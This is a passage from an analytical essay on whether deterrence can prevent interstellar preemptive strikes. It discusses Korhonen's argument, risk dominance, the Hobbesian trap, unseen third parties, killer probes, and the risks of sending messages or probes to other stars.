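Peace and war are both stable, because striking a peaceful neighbour lowers a side's payoff from 0 to −20, and holding back against an aggressive one lowers it from −60 to −100. Both sides prefer peace, but war is risk-dominant because, if the neighbour is equally likely to strike or hold back, holding back loses 50 on average and striking loses 40. Striking is the better choice whenever the neighbour's probability of striking is above one-third.

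Risk dominance matters because the two sides never have exactly the same information. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, model two groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last as long as neither gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. If their estimates differ even slightly, peace lasts only if it is risk-dominant. For evenly matched groups, this means the loss from attacking a peaceful opponent must be greater than the loss a group avoids by striking back at once instead of being caught by surprise. In the table, the first loss is 20 and the second is 40, so peace fails.

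Korhonen's argument concerns only the loss from attacking a peaceful neighbour, but long distances also reduce the advantage of striking first. On Earth, a surprise attack can destroy missiles before the enemy launches them. Between civilizations 200 light years apart, even weapons moving at nearly light speed would have to leave at least 200 years before the enemy's to stop them. If the two sides launched within 200 years of each other, both would be hit, and the −60 in the table would become −100. Striking would then be no better than holding back even against a neighbour certain to attack, and worse against any other. Peace would therefore be risk-dominant, as it is in this example whenever the loss from a war in which both strike is greater than 80.

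Korhonen does not make this point in favour of deterrence, and it applies only if the two civilizations become dangerous at about the same time. One may be millions of years ahead of the other. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that unequal strength can help peace, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side would gain little from a surprise attack. But the weaker side must have enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive, and a civilization that has only just discovered radio may have none that can reach another star.

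Fear can also spread from a few aggressive civilizations to all the others. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) shows this with a similar game in which each side knows its own cost of attacking but not its opponent's. Suppose that a civilization loses 100 if it is caught by surprise and gains 5 if it surprises a peaceful opponent, and that its cost of attacking is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 90. Only the 5.6 percent with costs below 5 would attack an opponent they knew to be peaceful. A civilization with a cost of 8 would prefer peace. But if it holds back, its 5.6 percent chance of meeting an aggressor gives it an average loss of 5.6. If it strikes, its average loss is only about 3.3, because the likely gain from surprising a peaceful opponent offsets much of its cost. It therefore strikes, which gives civilizations with slightly higher costs a reason to strike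 too, until all of them do.

The spread stops if enough civilizations would rather be attacked than attack. If costs ranged up to 200 instead of 90, half of all civilizations would hold back even if they were certain to be attacked, and only about 5 percent would attack. Baliga and Sjöström also find that talk can almost eliminate the trap, even when lying carries no penalty, provided that truly aggressive opponents are rare. The claim about alien language is therefore important, because talk would not help if nobody could understand the messages.

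In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024), Kuusela and Roy contrast Korhonen's argument with that of Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, then test the Hobbesian trap in a computer simulation. The simulated civilizations grow in technology at different speeds, observe one another imperfectly, and can hide, attack or do nothing. Selfish civilizations always produced a warlike universe. Even civilizations that preferred not to destroy others sometimes attacked a growing neighbour when they were unsure of its intentions. But attacks in the simulation arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target, so it doesn't test whether the delays and failures Korhonen relies on would be enough to prevent attacks driven by fear.

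### Parties nobody has seen

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis consider only two players, and in Kuusela and Roy's simulation every civilization knows where all the others are. A real attacker could never be sure it had found everyone. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, from work on alien contact and on human conflict, and found that ten assume a known set of players. Korhonen's is one of the six that allow for unseen parties.

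Dam asks how far a civilization can trust an answer that ignores unseen parties. Suppose it has worked out which choice would let it survive longest if none of them did anything. Dam calculates the highest probability it can give to an unseen party acting and still be sure that this choice is better on average, whatever else it believes about such parties. Acting here means attacking the civilization, helping it, or striking the neighbour it has found. Time runs in steps, each long enough for a nearby party to respond, and the threshold is

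*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Here *m* is the extra survival time, in steps, that the choice gives if no unseen party acts, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. *a* is the chance of surviving a step without being attacked or helped. Unseen parties could shift the comparison in favour of the other choice by at most *a*(*n* − 1).

In Dam's main example, a civilization faces a known aggressor that will attack in every later step. The civilization has a 90 percent chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks. The aggressor's attacks succeed 99 percent of the time, and the civilization's succeed 90 percent of the time. Over two later steps, the civilization can expect to survive 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, a difference of 0.722. Even against an enemy certain to attack, then, the case for striking is secure only if the chance that an unseen party acts is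 at most 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 44.5 percent.

| Later steps | Threshold | Threshold if unseen parties never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls over long periods because a powerful helper could keep the civilization alive for many steps. Without help, the civilization would survive only about ten steps on average, even if nobody attacked it. If unseen parties never help, the threshold hardly changes. If they are too far away to respond soon, it rises. Over six later steps, for example, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no response can arrive before the fifth, although the civilization could never be certain that nobody was closer.

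In Korhonen's example, 95 percent confidence that no third party will act leaves a 5 percent chance that one will. That 5 percent is well below the threshold in Dam's example over two or six later steps, but above it over two hundred. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Korhonen counts only third parties that attack the aggressor, while Dam counts any that get involved.

Above the threshold, restraint is the better choice under some beliefs about unseen parties, but striking is still better under others. An argument for restraint that ignores unseen parties is limited in the same way, because those parties might attack a civilization that did nothing or help one that struck.

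Dam gives an example in which striking protects the attacker by accident. A strong enemy already knows where a civilization is and can make one attack. If the civilization strikes its neighbour, it also reveals itself to a weak enemy, which attacks before the strong one does and usually fails. The strong enemy is then less sure of finding its target alive, so it attacks someone else. With Dam's numbers, the civilization survives an average of 4.87 steps out of seven if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

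This requires an unusual combination of enemies, but it shows that the presence of witnesses need not favour restraint. Korhonen's formula counts third parties only as a danger to civilizations that strike. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, also think that the existence of unseen civilizations favours peace, but their reason is that if there are many of them, something may be keeping them from attacking one another. Korhonen's argument works only if witnesses are more likely to punish an aggressor than to attack a civilization that has done nothing. Their fear of a proven aggressor is a reason to expect this, but a witness frightened enough to strike an aggressor might also strike a peaceful neighbour that could become one.

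## What deterrence implies for the Fermi paradox and for contact

Korhonen started from two explanations of the silence that assume hostility: civilizations destroy one another, or they hide because they expect to be destroyed. His argument weakens the first explanation much more than the second.

Destruction can explain the silence only if almost no civilization escapes it. If a thousand civilizations in the galaxy became conspicuous enough for humans to detect, and each had a one percent chance of surviving until we noticed it, about ten would still be there to find. Losses on this scale are hard to believe if most preventive attacks are bad gambles.

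But a civilization is safe only if deterrence works on every neighbour that could attack it. If each of a thousand civilizations has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being impossible to deter, the chance that the galaxy contains at least one such aggressor is 99.3 percent. Most aggressors could reach only their own surroundings, and civilizations elsewhere would emit as many signals as before. An aggressor with self-replicating weapons might reach the whole galaxy.

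### Killer probes

David Brin discussed this possibility in a 1983 survey of explanations for the silence. After a single launch, deadly probes would travel from star to star, build copies of themselves from local material and destroy any civilization they found.

Deterrence works on decision-makers who have something to lose. The builders of self-replicating probes may have died out millions of years ago or lost control of them, and the probes themselves have no cities to threaten. Destroying a thousand probes would not stop the rest from making replacements. Korhonen hopes that even irrational civilizations can be deterred, but that hope does not extend to probes that no one controls.

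Korhonen again answers that an ancient enemy would have posted sentinels here long ago. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a civilization travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Probes programmed to sterilize every planet with life should therefore have reached Earth before humans existed.

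Their orders might be narrower, though. Waiting is foolish for an attacker 200 light years away, because its information is old and its weapons are slow. A sentinel inside the solar system would have neither problem and could safely wait until its target became dangerous. Humanity's survival suggests that no sentinel here treats radio as the trigger, but one waiting for the first starship would have had no reason to act yet. We might not know it was there, because people have barely begun to search for such objects, as Vidal and colleagues point out. Radio could still be the trigger if the nearest sentinel were ten light years away. If it detected a signal sent in 1940 and set out at 0.1*c*, it would arrive in 2050.

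Killer probes should also leave traces. A machine that could copy itself and destroy civilizations could also settle the systems it cleared, and machines that settled would soon outnumber those that moved on. We should be able to see their industry. Killer probes are the one version of the mutual destruction explanation that deterrence cannot weaken, but they fit the evidence only if they spare planets like Earth for a long time and stay inconspicuous.

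### Fear without attacks

Civilizations could still hide even if Korhonen is right, because hiding depends only on what they believe, and a civilization that stays silent has no chance to discover that its fear of attack is mistaken. Even a government that accepted his reasoning might prefer to hide, since he does not rule out extinction and the benefits of contact are uncertain. The fear also has some basis in physics, since a craft at the extreme speed considered in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* would arrive only about 0.15 seconds after the light it had given off a year earlier.

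Hiding can explain the Fermi paradox only if nearly every civilization hides and succeeds. A civilization can switch off its transmitters but cannot easily disguise its planet. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, note that observers near the plane of Earth's orbit would see Earth pass in front of the Sun once a year and could probably find evidence of life in its atmosphere. Hiding could therefore conceal technology but not life, and would give little protection from anyone willing to attack living planets on suspicion.

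Silence is also poor evidence of fear. Wright and colleagues describe what Alexander Zaitsev, who has sent several messages to the stars, called the "SETI paradox": if every civilization listens and none transmits, every search fails. That could happen because listening takes fewer resources than transmitting. Civilizations may still be hiding, but the silence is no better evidence for that than for less frightening explanations.

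If many civilizations hide, many could see an attack without the attacker knowing they exist. That makes attacking more dangerous, which gives civilizations less reason to hide out of fear.

### If humanity found a neighbour

Jebari and Asker consider what detecting a nearby civilization would imply. It would suggest that many more exist unseen, because a close neighbour would be an extraordinary coincidence if civilizations were very rare. In Korhonen's model of the galaxy as a disk, even 94,000 civilizations scattered at random would give only about a 5 percent chance of one or more within 100 light years. Finding one that close would therefore be strong evidence against a much emptier galaxy.

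If the galaxy is crowded but humanity and its neighbour have both survived, some mechanism may be stopping civilizations from attacking one another. Jebari and Asker argue that the two would then avoid the Hobbesian trap, provided each assumed that the other was unlikely to attack.

This second step is weaker. Perhaps nobody has attacked either side because nobody had noticed them, in which case the discovery ends that protection. Both sides must also reach the same comforting conclusion without being able to communicate it. But Jebari and Asker do make an assumption about unseen parties, and Dam shows that making one is necessary when such parties are likely to act. Cooperation can gain the most from such assumptions. If unseen parties never help the deciding civilization, and it knows its neighbour completely, the case for cooperating can hold even when an unseen party is almost certain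 to act.

Distance could help restrain attack. For example, a mature civilization spread throughout the Milky Way might be at war with one spread throughout Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Lasers powered by a whole galaxy's stars would strike without warning, but the attacker's targeting information would be five million years old when the beams arrived. The lasers could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but not habitats that changed course at random. Projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but at 0.9*c* they would take about 280,000 years longer than light to arrive. A defender who saw the launch could use that time to prepare, and a small push would then be enough to make a projectile miss. An invasion fleet would have to slow down, and rockets powerful enough to stop it would be visible for thousands of years. A well-prepared defender should therefore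 need far less energy than its attacker.

This peace would differ from Korhonen's. The attacker would hold back because it had little to gain, whether or not it feared punishment. Strong defences would even protect an aggressor from revenge.

This offers humanity little comfort, because the defender's advantage is smaller between neighbouring stars and a species on one planet cannot dodge. A beam of 10³⁵ watts, far more power than one star could supply, would deliver enough energy to pull the Earth apart in about two thousandths of a second. If a civilization is easy to destroy when young but almost impossible to destroy once mature, a frightened neighbour has a strong reason to attack early. American advocates of preventive war in the early 1950s likewise believed they had limited time to act.

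### Sending messages

Korhonen nevertheless thinks supporters of METI have grounds for "cautious optimism". He argues that civilizations not far ahead of humanity would probably be deterred from attacking it. Civilizations too advanced to fear humanity could probably find it without a message and would have little reason to harm it. Any hostile listener would also have to consider that the message might be bait.

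Korhonen is probably right about near equals, though their inability to attack protects humanity at least as much as deterrence does. A civilization at our present level has no weapon that can reach another star. One that could only just build a probe as fast as Daedalus (0.12*c*) would need more than 400 years to hit a target 50 light years away, and by then Earth might be able to hit back.

METI's defenders often claim that superior civilizations can find us anyway. Wright and colleagues list this argument alongside the claims that the chance of harm is unknowable and that METI's benefits outweigh a tiny risk. Some messages do add little to humanity's exposure. James Benford, in Centauri Dreams' *Whispering At The Stars* (2017), concluded that radio telescopes like ours could not detect one transmission from that year as a message. A larger telescope might detect its energy, but only by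 adding up the signal over time, which would destroy the content.

METI can succeed only by reaching a civilization that would otherwise have missed us, or one that knows about us and is waiting for an invitation. In the first case, the message increases our exposure, so Korhonen's argument depends on the listener having no reason to attack. He argues this only for civilizations too strong to fear humanity.

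The remaining case is the one Korhonen wrote the paper about, a listener that could destroy humanity now but fears what humanity may become. His comparison of humanity with the Soviet Union before its first atomic bomb is less reassuring than he suggests, because the Soviet army could already overrun Europe. Humanity has no comparable way to hurt an alien civilization, so it can deter an attack only through its possible future strength or through third parties.

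Humanity's main protection is the short time attackers would have to act. Korhonen argues that if human technology keeps advancing at its present pace, they must strike this century or face a civilization with a sizable presence in space that is building its first interstellar craft. If they learned of humanity from stray radio signals, they would need forces ready within about 100 light years of Earth.

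Even 100 light years is too far for a signal that left Earth in 1940 to provoke an attack that arrives by 2100, since the signal and the weapon would have only 160 years in total to make their journeys. The table gives the greatest distance from which such an attack is possible, and the chance that at least one civilization is that close if civilizations are scattered at random through Korhonen's disk.

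| Weapon speed | Farthest attacker (light years) | Chance with 1,000,000 civilizations | Chance with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly *c* | 80 | 24% | 2.7% |
| 0.5*c* | 53 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.12*c* | 17 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The chance of an attack is lower still, since the neighbour would also have to be armed, hostile and ready to launch at once.

New messages add even less danger this century. A message sent in 2026 could bring an attack by 2100 only from a civilization within 37 light years, and even if the galaxy has a million civilizations, the chance that one is that close is under 3 percent. Korhonen does not make this calculation, but it supports his optimism better than the Soviet comparison does. The argument depends on humanity spreading beyond Earth on schedule. If everyone still lives on one planet in 2300, a civilization 137 light years away will have had time to receive today's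 message and hit Earth with a weapon.

### Messages as bait

Korhonen's last reason for optimism is a tactic he calls "bear-baiting". An advanced civilization worried about hostile neighbours might watch over a weak one, or build a decoy that imitates a weak civilization's signals, and then destroy any attacker. A message from Earth could be such bait, so a cautious aggressor should hesitate.

If one in twenty apparently weak civilizations were bait, and attacking bait were always fatal, an attacker would face a 5 percent risk of total loss from bait alone. That is within the 1 to 10 percent range that Korhonen thinks sufficient for deterrence. If this danger were new and independent, it would raise the risk in his main example from 18.5 to 22.6 percent. But his formula already includes a chance that third parties intervene, which covers a civilization watching over its bait.

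Nobody knows whether one in twenty is a reasonable figure. Decoys are worth building only if there are aggressors to catch, so a peaceful galaxy should contain few decoys. An old observer might also have watched Earth's atmosphere for millions of years before the first radio signal, and a decoy would need the same history to convince it.

*Strategic Communication Protocols for Interstellar Objects Using a Threat-Communication Viability Index* (2025) draws the opposite advice from the same appearance of weakness. It deals with objects from outside the solar system that might be alien craft, and recommends sending them messages only under an existential threat, because an unprompted message could suggest distress, naivety or misplaced confidence as well as curiosity. It dismisses the possibility that the sender would seem truly superior, because the craft could observe human technology for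 itself. A craft that close would be just as unlikely to believe the message was bait. Korhonen's argument works better on distant listeners who know little about Earth.

### Who may send, and who may answer

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are much more pessimistic than Korhonen. They call contact an underestimated existential risk and argue that even knowing a neighbour's location is dangerous. Once the location is public, anyone with a suitable transmitter can make contact, and the two civilizations may then fall into the Hobbesian trap. Their warning applies to passive searches as well as to METI, because a successful search would reveal a neighbour's location.

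Korhonen mostly considers whether a listener would attack an unsuspecting humanity, while Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis consider what happens once both sides know about each other. Distance should weaken the trap they describe, as it weakens other first strikes, but they are right that one careless sender could commit everyone else to contact.

Keeping a discovery secret would conflict with current practice. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' latest rules, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), discoverers should report a confirmed detection promptly and openly, with the underlying data, and should not reply until after international consultations. Secrecy also has dangers. Responding to a proposal for strict security around searches, Wright and colleagues warned that such measures might provoke the conflicts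 between states that they were meant to prevent.

The declaration covers only replies, which should wait for international consultation. A footnote excludes messages sent before any confirmed detection, and Wright and colleagues found no significant restrictions on METI in 2022, so people who have heard nothing may transmit without that consultation.

*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) describes three approaches to such first messages. "Precautionary malevolence" assumes that contact would probably do net harm and is consistent with a moratorium. "Assumed benevolence" assumes that contact would bring net benefits. The paper also proposes "preliminary neutrality", which would allow searching and sending until one of them succeeds. Korhonen's argument fits neutrality best, because it argues against one kind of attack but doesn't show that contact would do any good.

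The case for caution often rests on an asymmetry. Beijing Daily's *地外文明准则更新 “不要回答”仍是铁律* (2026), which covers the new declaration, argues that mistaking a friend for an enemy loses only a friendship, while the opposite mistake may lead to deaths. It also grants that interstellar war would be extremely expensive and its rewards very uncertain. The asymmetry is real, but it cannot settle the matter without an estimate of how likely enemies are and how valuable a friend might be. A friend that could help humanity survive some other disaster would be very valuable.

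### Why probes are riskier than messages

Korhonen is more cautious about interstellar probes than about messages. Both reveal that their senders exist, but a fast probe also shows that the senders can devastate a planet.

In his example, humans send a probe to fly past a star that seems uninhabited. A civilization is hiding there, perhaps out of paranoid fear, and the probe accidentally damages it. The inhabitants see no alternative but to strike back and prevent further "attacks".

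Here the arguments for humanity's safety count against it. The inhabitants have evidence of aggression and can trace the probe's path back towards the Sun, so they have little doubt about whom to blame. Any third party that learns of the collision has the same evidence. Humanity's neighbours would also have learned from the mission that humans were no longer helpless. So the capability that Korhonen expects to deter attackers is also the one most likely to alarm them.

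Korhonen proposes that mission planners should have to establish one of two things beyond reasonable doubt: that the target system has no intelligent life, or that the mission will not even appear dangerous to any intelligent life there. He admits that life that does not want to be found would be hard to detect. If hiding is common, even a careful survey may not satisfy the first condition, and planners will have to rely on the second.

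Planners could at least make the probe small. A one-gram probe moving at 0.2*c* carries the energy of about 440 tons of TNT, compared with 145 gigatons for a craft like Daedalus, so it could wreck a space habitat but not a planet. They could also aim it well away from any known world. Neither precaution would reassure an observer worried about what the same builders might launch next.
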